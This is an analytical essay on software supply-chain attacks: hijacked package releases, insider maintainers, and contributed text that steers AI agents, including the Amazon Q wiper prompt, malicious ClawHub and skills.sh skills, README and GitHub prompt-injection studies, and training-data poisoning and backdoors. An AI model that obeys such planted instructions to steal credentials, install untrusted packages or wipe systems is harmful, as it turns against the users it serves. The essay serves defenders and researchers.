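A patient insider gets past protections that stop outsiders and account thieves. The insider's login and signature are genuine, and the insider can explain away problems that others notice, as Tan did. The insider can also choose a project that is embedded deep in other software, whereas a thief is limited to whatever credentials they can get.

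Open Source Security (2025), a site run by the security specialist Josh Bressers, found that about half of the 13,000 most downloaded npm packages have only one maintainer each. Ferreira (2026), in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, reports that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two people per project. Many of these maintainers would be as glad of help as Tarr was, which gives attackers plenty of openings.

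Building trust over a long period may also be getting easier. AWS reports that attackers now publish useful packages and maintain them for weeks or months before making them malicious, and that some try to join existing projects instead. It adds that generative AI can produce plausible code histories and invented maintainers. An attacker who can automate much of the work that Tan did could try to join many projects at once and would need to succeed with only one.

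### The case for worrying about stolen credentials instead

The opposing argument starts with the effort involved, since few attackers would spend two years earning access that they could get in a day by deceiving someone who already has it. Vanderlee and Carrera say that open-source attacks usually take much less planning than older attacks on commercial software, and that the very large campaigns of 2025 and 2026 are a significant expansion. They expect other attackers to copy these campaigns.

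Such attacks do damage even when defenders respond fast. npm removed the malicious versions of axios within three hours, yet Google helped affected customers in at least 13 countries. The security company Wiz, which AWS cites, found that the attack on debug and chalk reached roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Credentials stolen in one attack can also be used to carry out another. On this view, maintainers who spend their few spare hours guarding against another insider like Jia Tan may leave an old account like Mastra's unsecured.

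This argument is right to put stolen credentials first, because they account for more of the known damage and the remedies take little effort and don't require anyone to judge a volunteer's character. Calling insiders a distraction goes too far, though, because the best remedies for theft can fail to stop them. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend waiting at least 24 hours before installing a new release, and GitHub's updating tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default. A three-day wait would have kept out the bad releases of axios and Mastra. It would also have worked for colors, since Squires didn't try to be subtle. It would have failed against event-stream, where the bad code stayed up for 52 days, and xz, where it stayed up for more than a month.

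### Insiders nobody has found

Those two delays suggest that the count misses some insider attacks. Vanderlee and Carrera observe that open-source attacks tend to be noisy, so people find and publicise them quickly. A release from a hijacked account often surprises the real maintainers, who can raise the alarm, but this safeguard is missing when the maintainer is the attacker. People discovered both the event-stream and xz attacks by luck, and Snyk thinks the event-stream attack would probably have lasted much longer without the stray warning. Anchore (2025), a company that sells tools for checking software components, says of attacks like xz that "it's likely there are more".

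An insider can also plant a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake. Even if somebody finds and fixes it, it is recorded as a bug, so the count of insider attacks leaves it out.

The bias is almost certainly real but limited. To use invented figures, suppose investigators knew of 190 hijackings and 4 insiders, having found 95% of hijackings but only a quarter of insiders. The true numbers would be 200 and 16, and the insiders' share would rise from about 2% to about 7%. For insiders to be as common as hijackers, investigators would have to be finding only one insider in fifty. That is possible for spies who never use what they plant, but harder to believe of thieves, because missing money gives victims a reason to investigate.

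An undetected insider may still have access to a project, while a hijacker has usually lost it within days. This is a reason to protect the most widely used projects against insiders even if they are rare, but it is not evidence for any particular estimate of how many there are.

### Judging contributors by country or employer

If insiders are hard to detect by their work, people may look at who contributors are instead. Two disputes in 2025 were about this approach.

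In May the security company Hunted Labs warned about easyjson, a package for the Go programming language. Its report, quoted in *The Russian Open Source Project That We Can't Live Without*, found that Moscow-based employees of VK, a Russian internet company, completely controlled the package. Russian state-owned entities control VK, and one of its leaders is under US and EU sanctions. US government systems and many large companies use easyjson. Hunted Labs presented no malicious code, but argued that Russia could wait and use such a package when it chose. Its comparison of a hidden flaw to a "sleeper cell" appears in Cybersecurity Help's *Widely used Easyjson tool tied to Russia's VK poses national security risk*.

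In August Hunted Labs raised a similar concern about fast-glob, a utility that finds files. Its sole maintainer is a developer at Yandex, another Russian internet company, and more than 30 US Defense Department systems rely on it (Slashdot, *Defense Department Reportedly Relies On Utility Written by Russian Dev*). There was again no evidence of wrongdoing, but Hunted Labs objected that such an important package had no outside oversight. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Nelson, 2026) has since argued more generally that national security assessments almost entirely overlook the software that countries share.

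Anchore replied that the maintainers of both packages were open about being in Russia, whereas a hostile agency would give a false location and nothing on GitHub would reveal it. Most popular projects list no location, and a project owned in one country usually has contributors in many others. Anchore also asked who would decide which countries deserve suspicion. Bressers, writing more angrily at Open Source Security, said the Russians would use a name like Jia Tan. He called a lone maintainer's country irrelevant and said the risk was that such people are overworked and badly paid.

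The replies are right about detection. Nobody knows where Tan or right9ctrl lived. Mastra's attackers were North Korean, but they used someone else's account, so checking the account owner's nationality would have found nothing. Node-ipc is the one case where international politics plainly drove a maintainer to attack users, and the victims were people in Russia and Belarus.

Checking identities without regard to nationality would do somewhat better. It might have deterred Tan and right9ctrl, although a state can supply convincing identity documents. It could not have stopped Squires or Miller, who acted under their own names, or the attackers who hijacked honest people's accounts. It would also drive away volunteers with good reasons to stay anonymous.

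The replies are weaker on coercion. A government or an employer can put pressure on even an honest maintainer, and being open about living in Moscow does not protect him from that. Anchore concedes that easyjson could become dangerous one day, but says the same of every other library. That is true, though the chances need not be equal, and a defence ministry can reasonably prefer not to depend on a company that a rival state controls. It can act on that preference without accusing anyone, by keeping its own copy of the package and having someone read each change before adopting it. The same precaution would also work if someone stole a maintainer's password, wherever the maintainer lived.

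## Does building on open source make AI agents unusually exposed?

Mastra was one of several AI projects whose users received malicious releases in 2026. Attackers also published bad versions of LiteLLM and of Microsoft's agent framework. These cases seem to support the view that AI agents are especially exposed to anyone who can tamper with open-source code. The argument for that view has four premises:

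1. Many agents depend on the same few packages, so one bad release reaches many of them.
2. Companies often install new releases before anyone has inspected them.
3. The machines that build and run agents hold valuable credentials and permissions.
4. A bad component can change what an agent does, as well as steal from the machine it runs on.

There is good evidence that shared packages, hasty installation and valuable credentials expose AI agents to attack, but banks and online shops have the same problems. The risk that an attacker could change an agent's behaviour is more specific to agents, though attackers have made little use of this so far.

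### LiteLLM and the compromised security scanner

On 24 March 2026, attackers published to PyPI two malicious versions of LiteLLM, software that connects programs to many companies' language models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, which LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline. Someone had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM believes this is how the attackers got the credentials to publish under its name. They apparently uploaded the versions straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. The source code on GitHub did not contain the malicious code, so reading it would not have revealed the attack.

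LiteLLM was still investigating when it gave this explanation. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) presents the Trivy link as established and adds that the same exposure led to malicious releases of telnyx, a package for a phone and messaging service. PyPI's staff worked with both projects on the recovery, so they may have seen more of the evidence.

Trivy was only part of the process that checked and built LiteLLM, so it would not appear on a list of the packages LiteLLM needs to run. Even so, an attacker seems to have been able to use it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. An agent's owner therefore depends on the tools its suppliers use, including their security tools.

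The malicious versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. It stopped new releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials and hired Mandiant, Google's security investigators. It then compared its earlier releases, from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, with the matching source code and found them clean. On 30 March it released a new version from a rebuilt pipeline.

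### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads. A company deciding which of its builds to check needs to know which figure is right.

The download count supports the longer figure of 152 minutes over the shorter one of 40. People install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would be about 68,000 installations across all versions in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two bad versions alone. In 152 minutes there would be about 258,000 installations, and the bad versions would make up 46% of them. That is plausible if slightly under half of installations take the newest version. An unusual surge in downloads could make the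 40-minute figure fit too, but PyPI carried out the quarantine and should have the better records.

If the bad versions did appear at 10:39, PyPI blocked them at about 13:11. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check for damage, which is safer than relying on its estimate. But the script it posted to help users find affected builds only checks up to 12:44 by default, so it could miss almost half an hour of bad installations.

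### Two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents. People usually install it through a PyPI package called agent-framework, which mainly installs the framework's other packages. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a report for the security company Wiz, gives the most precise timeline of the attack on this package. A malicious version, 1.26.1, appeared at 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026, and a second, 1.26.2, followed at 21:08.

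KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* reports that someone restored the last clean version during those 33 minutes, while researchers at OX Security, another security company, were studying the bad one. The attacker then published again. Removing a release doesn't cancel the credential used to publish it, and whoever cleaned up the first release had evidently not yet found or cancelled that credential. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the end of the attack at roughly 21:20, for a total of 45 minutes. Wiz's timeline shows both versions removed by about 21:30.

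The malicious code ran whenever Python started on an affected installation, even if no program there used the framework. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) points out that a company could be at risk without running an agent. An automated test of an unrelated program could be enough to trigger the code.

Microsoft has said little publicly. In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) apologised on 25 November for the closure of the project's GitHub repository and called it a necessary precaution. Le Monde Informatique reports that Microsoft confirmed two unauthorised releases, said the framework's other packages were unaffected, and gave no date for reopening the repository. Three days before that statement, KBY Technologies had noted that Microsoft had not said how the attacker was able to publish. The Register, a technology news site, had suggested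 that someone got into an administrator's GitHub account, but nobody had confirmed this.

The repository had no record of version 1.26.1, and its main code was clean. Genuine releases come with a matching version of the framework's core package, but this one did not. Read infers from this that someone may have built the release outside the normal process and uploaded it directly, as apparently happened with LiteLLM.

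Microsoft had already suffered a similar attack in May. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-207* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish three malicious versions of the durabletask package within 35 minutes. StepSecurity, a build-pipeline security company, found that those versions had no matching releases in Microsoft's repository either. Wiz has not linked the two attacks, and this resemblance is weak evidence of a connection because anyone with a stolen publishing credential might upload directly.

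A hijacked account or stolen credential is the most likely explanation for November too. A release could also be "unauthorised" if an employee with genuine publishing rights made it without Microsoft's approval, but no public evidence points to an insider.

### From downloads to victims

Aikido puts agent-framework's downloads at about 190,000 a month, which averages to about 200 in 45 minutes across all versions. If the package's users are as likely as LiteLLM's to download the newest version, perhaps 80 to 100 of those 200 downloads were malicious. The number could be higher, because the attack happened during the US working afternoon, when downloads are probably above average.

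Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims. A build server may download the same package dozens of times a day, once for every test run. Security researchers download malicious packages to study them, and some companies automatically copy everything on PyPI without running it. These downloads inflate the count. But the count can also be too low, because one build may copy a malicious package into a product that then runs on hundreds of machines.

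The number of messages the attacker received provides a rough check on the estimate. The attacker sent the stolen data to a free public service that limits how many messages it stores, and Read confirmed that it had captured at most 50 messages. Some of these may have come from the same machine. But KBY Technologies reports that the service was returning errors when researchers tested it, so other victims' data may never have arrived. A reasonable guess is that the attack reached dozens of machines rather than thousands.

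That is far below LiteLLM's 119,000 downloads, mostly because people install LiteLLM about 400 times as often. But even a few victims can matter if one of them publishes software. The LiteLLM attack seems to have begun with credentials stolen from a single project.

### Whether agents share more packages than other software

One package can reach many agents. Most of the Python agent frameworks that Huang and colleagues examined require pydantic, for example. LiteLLM also spreads indirectly. According to its security notice, agent frameworks and tool servers might have installed it without the user asking.

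These figures would show that agents are unusually exposed only if they were higher than the figures for other software, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj et al., 2026) cites earlier research on npm, which found that a small number of well-connected maintainer accounts could affect large parts of the registry. The connection between xz and the login service was a similar case that did not involve AI. Agents probably inherited this problem from the software they are built on.

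Shifat and colleagues also collected 295 public security notices about packages related to language models, published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026, and found no new kind of coding weakness. The most common flaws let an attacker slip commands or code into a program's input, a problem programmers have struggled with for decades. This counts against the idea that AI code is flawed in some special way. It is weaker evidence about planted flaws, because security notices mostly describe mistakes.

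In the same study, the researchers sorted a random sample of 100 notices by type of risk and placed 44 under "supply chain", which covers compromised models, data, tools and dependencies. A notice can belong in this category because an ordinary mistake in one package endangers the programs that use it, so the 44 notices are not necessarily cases of deliberate tampering.

### Whether agents' owners install releases too quickly

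PyPI's report on the malicious LiteLLM releases shows how quickly users install new versions. From the number of malicious downloads, it estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took the latest version. The first user report of malware came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If downloads arrived at a steady rate, people had downloaded the malicious versions about 60,000 times by then.

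This percentage counts installations rather than companies, so it probably overstates how many organisations leave LiteLLM unpinned. A company that reinstalls everything from scratch a thousand times a day counts a thousand times, while one that installed a pinned version in January and hasn't reinstalled it since isn't counted. The percentage is still the right figure for an attacker's chances, because every fresh installation is another opportunity.

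PyPI offers no comparison with packages outside AI. The telnyx releases stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM's, so slow detection, at least, isn't unique to AI projects. AI developers may well update faster than most, because their tools change so often. But people also installed event-stream and colors automatically, years before the current AI boom.

### What the machines hold

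An attacker who gets code onto a machine can usually take the credentials stored there, and the machines in these attacks held many. The agent-framework malware searched for keys to Microsoft's Azure cloud, GitHub, OpenAI and Hugging Face, and for passwords belonging to other programs running on the same computer. LiteLLM is an especially good target because a company that uses it as a central gateway may keep its keys for all its model providers there.

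However, the credentials the attackers most wanted were not unique to agents. Aikido thinks the November attack did the most harm on build servers, which compile and test software and often hold the keys to publish it. The analysts KBY Technologies cites largely agree. Banks and games companies also use build servers. The malware in durabletask, a package for running long tasks on Azure whether or not they involve AI, also targeted cloud credentials.

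Agents add risk because they have permission to act without a person approving each step. The travel-booking agent must be able to spend money and write to airlines to be useful. A payroll system can also move money, but companies have only a few of these and guard them closely. If companies give agents similar powers in every department, many more machines will be worth attacking. This is a good reason to expect the risk to grow, although the attacks of 2026 mostly exploited access that developers' machines already had.

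### Changing what an agent does

The case for treating agents differently rests mainly on the fourth premise. Code hidden in a framework could change the text sent to the model or the actions taken on its output. An agent might then book the wrong hotel, leave out a warning or send a document to the wrong person, without any change to the model itself.

The strongest objection to the idea that AI agents are unusually exposed is that the known attackers did not turn agents against their users. The malicious versions of LiteLLM, agent-framework and Mastra's packages stole credentials or money, as malware did before agents existed. Ordinary software can also be turned against its users, as when the event-stream attacker altered the Copay wallet to steal from them.

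In June, according to StepSecurity, an attacker added settings to a code repository that told Cursor, an AI coding agent, to run a malicious program as though it were a normal part of setting up the project. The attacker used the account of the contributor whose credentials had figured in the durabletask attack, so either Microsoft had not fully shut the intruder out in May or someone had got back in. The settings did steer an agent, but the program was another credential thief, and the agent was only one way to launch it. The attacker had also arranged for an ordinary code editor to start the same program with no AI involved.

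A simple explanation for why thieves have not gone further is that profiting from control of an agent takes knowledge that differs from company to company. A stolen cloud key is valuable whoever it belonged to, but an attacker steering an agent has to know what it does, what it is allowed to do and how its owner would react. Someone who publishes a malicious release and expects to lose access within hours has no time to learn this.

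A patient insider does have time, and may want something other than money, such as influence over what a particular company's agents read or recommend. It would help this attacker that an agent can take a far wider range of actions than a program like Copay, whose code fixes what it can do. It would also help that language models make mistakes on their own, so an owner who sees an agent behave oddly may blame the model and never examine the packages around it. Freund investigated xz because logins were taking half a second longer than they should, but it is much harder to say exactly how an agent should have behaved.

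So the absence of such attacks is less reassuring about insiders than about the thieves who hijack popular packages. The fourth premise describes a real weakness, but attackers have barely used it so far. Public evidence of code that steers agents in a widely used package would make the premise much stronger.

### Pinning and waiting

Pinning protected some LiteLLM users. LiteLLM builds its official container image, a ready-made bundle of a program and everything it needs, from a list of exact versions, and customers who ran that image were unaffected. So was anyone who had pinned version 1.82.6 or earlier and did not update that day. PyPI recommends lockfiles that also record a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so that the installer rejects a file that has changed. It also recommends pinning the tools in a build pipeline.

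Pinning a dependency to a fixed version only postpones the decision to trust a new release, so a team that updates the pin within minutes of each release gains little protection.

A team can upgrade more safely by waiting before it installs a new release. Installers can now refuse anything newer than a chosen age, and PyPI uses three days as its example. Even a one-day wait would have kept out the bad releases of LiteLLM, telnyx and agent-framework, which were all gone within four hours.

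A waiting period also delays security fixes. The delay matters more if attackers already know about the flaw. Shifat and colleagues cite a study of 1,396 reported flaws in Python packages, which found that flaws often went unnoticed for more than three years. Three more days make little difference while nobody knows about a flaw. But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, and three days may be enough time for them to exploit it. For this reason, Dependabot and a similar tool called Renovate skip the waiting period for security updates by default. PyPI advises anyone who uses a waiting period to check for known flaws as well, so that urgent fixes still get through.

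Even if everyone waited before installing new releases, researchers could find malware by examining releases as they appear. OX Security was studying the first malicious agent-framework release within 33 minutes, and Microsoft's monitoring recorded the Mastra release after eight minutes. Waiting might still reduce the number of reports from users. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, some of whom may have noticed the malware only because they had installed it. If most companies adopted waiting periods, they would depend more on researchers' work, and some of them ought to help pay for it.

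### Narrow permissions

Narrow permissions limit the damage when bad code gets past pinning and waiting. A security scanner needs to read a project's code, but it doesn't need the credentials used to publish releases. If LiteLLM had kept those credentials away from its scanner, the theft would probably have failed. LiteLLM has since rebuilt its pipeline to run jobs in isolated environments and separate the release step from the rest.

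LiteLLM and telnyx have adopted PyPI's trusted publishing, which LangChain also uses. Trusted publishing doesn't protect a project if an attacker can trigger its release workflow. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which the AsyncAPI project's own workflows published malicious versions of its npm packages.

For the travel agent, narrow permissions might mean a payment card that works only with airlines and hotels, with a monthly limit, and access to booking emails but not the whole inbox. These limits will block some legitimate bookings, and somebody has to decide on each exception. If the agent asks for approval too often, its owner may start approving everything without reading it. Some components also need sensitive access to work. For example, a LiteLLM gateway needs the model providers' keys, although the company can still cap spending on each key.

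A malicious dependency may be able to override a spending limit written into an agent's code, because packages running in the same process as the agent can often change its settings. The bank that issued the card can instead enforce the limit from outside that process.

Such a card limit is also the most useful of these defences against an insider, because it works even if nobody ever finds the flaw. Waiting periods fail against someone as patient as Jia Tan, and companies that pinned their version of xz would eventually have updated to the bad release.

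## Contributed text that an agent obeys

If a travel company adds "offer refundable fares first" to its booking agent's instructions, the agent will usually start doing so, with no change to its code. Other people who can add text that the model reads may also be able to redirect it, so it matters who writes that text as well as who writes the code.

### Text as a component

In ordinary software, a wrong sentence in the documentation can mislead a person, but it doesn't change how the program runs. A language model, however, receives its owner's instructions and everything else it reads as a single stream of text. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, point out that the model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data.

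Skills and tool descriptions can direct an agent. A skill states when the agent should use it, according to *SkillScreen* (2026). Many software projects also keep a configuration file with rules for coding agents, such as which tests to run. Most projects have a README, an introductory page that usually explains how to install the software, and an agent asked to set up the project will normally follow those steps.

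Text gives an attacker less reliable control than code does, because a model may misread a sentence or decline to act on it, while a computer runs a line of code the same way every time. But the attacker doesn't need a software flaw. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a malicious skill can act through the agent's own logged-in sessions. In *Agents of Chaos*, a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) note that an instruction can also take effect long after someone plants it.

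### Amazon Q Developer 1.84.0

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant with an open-source extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. In July 2025, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of the extension, which contained planted instructions for the assistant to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the compromise to a GitHub token with overly broad permissions, used in the extension's build configuration. An outsider obtained the token and used it to add malicious code to the public repository, and the build pipeline automatically included that code in the release. AWS revoked the token, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and published 1.85.0. It found that the malicious code had reached users but could not run because of a syntax error.

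The press account came partly from someone who claimed responsibility in an interview with the news site 404 Media. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), this person submitted a pull request on 13 July and then received "admin credentials on a silver platter". The release followed on 17 July. The person also said the instructions were deliberately defective, as a warning about Amazon's security.

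These accounts differ on how the contributor got access. If someone at Amazon had knowingly handed over administrator rights, the contributor would have been an insider. According to AWS, the contributor was an outsider using a token that nobody had meant to give them. AWS is probably right, since it could check its own records and the contributor wanted to make Amazon look careless. The contributor may have obtained the token through the pull request, but AWS's bulletin doesn't mention a pull request. Outsiders can't determine whether the defect was deliberate, because an intentional syntax error looks the same as an accidental one.

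AWS's description also changed. In an early statement quoted by SC Media, AWS said someone had "attempted" an unapproved change. Its bulletin, as updated on 25 July, says that AWS distributed the malicious code. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, but that total covers every version, so the malicious version may have reached far fewer people.

This case comes close to supplying the missing evidence that a bad component can turn an agent against its users. A major company shipped such a component to the public, but an error in the code that carried the instructions kept them from taking effect. A misplaced character can stop a program, but a model can usually follow a misspelled sentence, so a similar error in a skill might have made no difference.

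### Trusted components and web pages

An agent can also come across harmful instructions by chance. While comparing hotels, the travel agent might open a hotel's page containing a line that tells AI assistants to recommend that hotel above all others. The agent has no reason to follow a hotel's instructions, so its developer can try to make it treat web pages only as information.

The same defence doesn't work for a skill, because the owner installed the skill so that the agent would follow it. An agent that ignored every instruction in its skills would be safe from malicious ones, but the skills would be useless. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li et al., 2026) makes this point about READMEs, arguing that agents are supposed to trust project documentation and that restricting this trust would make them worse at their job.

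Anyone with a GitHub account can report a problem to a public project, and the project's agent may then read the report. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million reports, pull requests and comments, mostly from late August 2025 to September 2026, for text that GitHub hides from people but agents still receive. They found 2,281 items aimed at AI agents. Two-thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, mostly from accounts with no connection to the project.

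A search of the READMEs of two million popular projects found attacks in four. There were only two distinct attacks, each of which also appeared in a renamed copy of the same project. In one, the project's lead developer, an insider, had added an instruction for visitors' agents to buy a digital token. Such cases appear to be rare, although the search did not cover visible instructions.

### How many skills are malicious

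Most of the counts of malicious skills come from ClawHub, a public store of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. In February 2026 the security company Koi (2026) reported 341 malicious skills out of 2,857, and later 824 out of more than 10,700. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined 66,157 ClawHub skills from 20 April. Automated analysis flagged 2,473 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious by reviewing each candidate's contents and behaviour when run.

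ESET (2026), another security company, scanned about 900,000 skills from several popular stores between March and May. It marked 25,000 as suspicious and blocked more than 3,000 as malicious. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) lists a further collection of 98,380 skills, 157 of them malicious.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, by 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | about 8% |
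| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| ESET | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Collection in *MaliciousSkillBench* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |

The highest share is about 75 times the lowest, and much of the gap probably comes from differences in when and where people looked. ClawHub was small in February, so one large campaign could account for a large part of its skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) studied 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and attributes them to a few large campaigns.

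Definitions also differ. ESET's malicious group includes tools for breaking into computer networks, which professional security testers also use, and a video skill that ESET blocked because its authors could later change it to steal the user's key. Neither is necessarily intended to harm the person who installs it. Snyk (2026) found critical security flaws in 13% of the skills it audited, but a flaw can be accidental.

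In *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, Palmer (2026) describes a significant rise in the number of malicious skills ESET found, from about 600 in March to over 3,000 in May. The total number of skills ESET had scanned grew faster over the same period, from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%.

Most malicious skills deliver old malware in a new way. In the *MalSkillBench* collection, 86% contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. A couple used an attack more specific to agents and redefined the agent's purpose so that it would spread the skill and collect other people's instructions.

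Nobody seems to have counted malicious tool servers on this scale. Attacks through tools and tool servers were the largest group among the 284 that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, but they counted methods in the literature, many of which may never have been used outside a laboratory. Individual cases do exist. Xygeni's *SkillLeak, Browser Credential Theft via MCP Skill* describes a package that connected agents to a tool server and contained code to steal passwords from the user's browser.

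### Clean for six days

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes in detail a campaign from July 2026. An attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name. The copies appeared on skills.sh, a store run by the cloud company Vercel, on 5 July. They were still identical to the originals, so a check at listing would have found nothing wrong. On 11 July the attacker added instructions that made agents download and run a program for stealing credentials.

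The skills were on the store's trending list that day and again later in the month. By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations for the whole family. Installation counts, like package download counts, are a poor guide to the number of victims, and this one combines installations of several skills that refer to one another. Zenity doesn't know how many people the campaign affected. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's warning.

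The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the malicious skills lasted 22 days. The attacker and the aim were the same, so the difference is probably due to the stores. Many researchers scan PyPI releases as they appear, and skill stores are newer. ClawHub does remove malicious skills, however. *From Instructions to Exploits* reports that only 23 of its 627 malicious skills could still be found on 15 July.

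TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity's wider search found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills. The Paperclip copyist was an outsider using a lookalike name, but the method of starting with a clean skill and making it malicious later would suit an insider even better, because the real Paperclip maintainers already have users and would not need to imitate anyone.

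### Whether agents follow planted text

Kao and colleagues added harmful instructions to 500 real READMEs and asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, to install the software. They counted an attack as successful only if a private file reached an outside server, and success rates reached 85%. In a separate simulation, four other models from that period tried to carry out the instructions in 46% to 79% of runs.

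Newer models do better against attacks people have actually posted. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks from GitHub on five recent models, one attempt each, with tools that only recorded what the model tried to do. Four models followed none of the attacks. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed eight. It was the smallest and fastest of the five, and small, fast models are a natural choice for an agent that reads every incoming report. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the four that followed none, returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, so it didn't do the legitimate task in those runs either.

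The replayed attacks were often easy to recognize, so they do not show that better models have solved the problem. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) made smaller changes to setup documents and tested nine combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Opus 4.8. The agents reliably noticed obvious misspellings in package names, but when a document sent them to an untrusted source for a package, they almost always installed it. Setup documents often name unusual sources for good reasons, so the request looked normal.

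The software around the model also affected whether an agent caught the attack. In one test, an agent caught it in all ten runs, but when Bagmar and Saraf changed only the software, the agent caught it in 9 of 30 runs. A simple program that checked names, sources and versions before each installation stopped most of the attacks, and it worked the same way whichever model the agent used.

The user's request also affects the risk. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted harmful scripts, rather than sentences, in 20 real projects and ran OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 on them 1,920 times. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, which means executing whatever is there, but in only 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug, which involves reading code selectively. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions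 produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the script had run.

### Whether text is easier to catch than code

Planted text is probably easier to catch than planted code, because anyone can read it. The Amazon Q instructions would have alarmed almost anybody who saw them. A manager at the travel company who can't program can still read a skill before installing it. Language models can also help. In tests by Kao and colleagues, GPT-4o flagged 90% of the READMEs that contained planted instructions and none of the clean ones, although it caught only 30% when the instructions were in a linked document.

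People did worse. Kao and colleagues gave 15 people from a European university three altered READMEs each and asked them to suggest improvements. None identified the planted instructions as suspicious. The researchers had asked them to review clarity, so the result doesn't measure how well a security specialist would do, but most people who read a README aren't looking for an attack. A reader may also see less than the agent does, as with the text that GitHub doesn't display.

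Even a careful reader can't always tell from the wording alone whether an instruction is an attack. "Copy the trip report to the shared folder" is a routine instruction if the folder belongs to the company and theft if it belongs to someone else. Nakibly and Babo's AI classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but people who looked at the project, the author and the surrounding text confirmed only 32 of them. Many of the others were harmless notes or a project's instructions to its own agents. The classifier also put 11 real attacks in a different category.

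Automatic scanners have the same difficulty, and some of them mainly examine code. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), one scanner ClawHub uses, VirusTotal, collects verdicts from about 70 antivirus programs and services that rate web addresses. Those programs may not recognise a harmful request written in ordinary English. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub listings. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. A company that avoided every flagged skill would lose nearly two-fifths of the store, while one that avoided only those that all three flagged would probably miss many malicious skills.

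Stricter scanners alone can't fix false alarms. *SkillsMetric* (2026) reports a manual check of the highest-scoring of 138,133 skills, most of which turned out to be legitimate security tools that have to mention dangerous things. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a finding that a skill with harmless content can still be risky if it gives an agent too much authority. A scanner would need information about what the owner wants the agent to do, and the skill doesn't contain it.

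Text is easier to read than code but often just as hard to judge. This helps an insider, because a maintainer's change to a project's installation steps looks plausible. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders before an agent reads it, but keeping text written by project members. That would stop most of the attacks they found but let an insider's text through. They also advise against giving agents that read public reports secrets or permissions they don't need, which would help against insiders too.

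## Poisoned training data

If the travel company finds a malicious skill on its booking agent, it can delete the skill, and the agent will stop following it. The effect of malicious training text is much harder to remove, because the text has already changed the model's weights. The developer can delete the text, but the weights stay the same until somebody retrains the model.

### What counts as poisoning

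Data poisoning means putting examples into a model's training data to change what the trained model does. It differs from ordinary bad data in intent. The web is full of mistakes, jokes and spam that a model may pick up, but their authors weren't trying to change a model. The two may be impossible to tell apart from the data alone, since a wrong answer on a forum looks the same whether its author was confused or malicious.

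The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes poisoning that makes a model worse in general from poisoning that plants a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so ordinary tests don't reveal it.

An investigator who finds planted code can point to the lines responsible, as Freund eventually could with xz. Nobody can isolate a poisoned document's effect on a model in the same way, because each training example slightly adjusts a huge number of weights and later examples adjust the same weights again. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, notes that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

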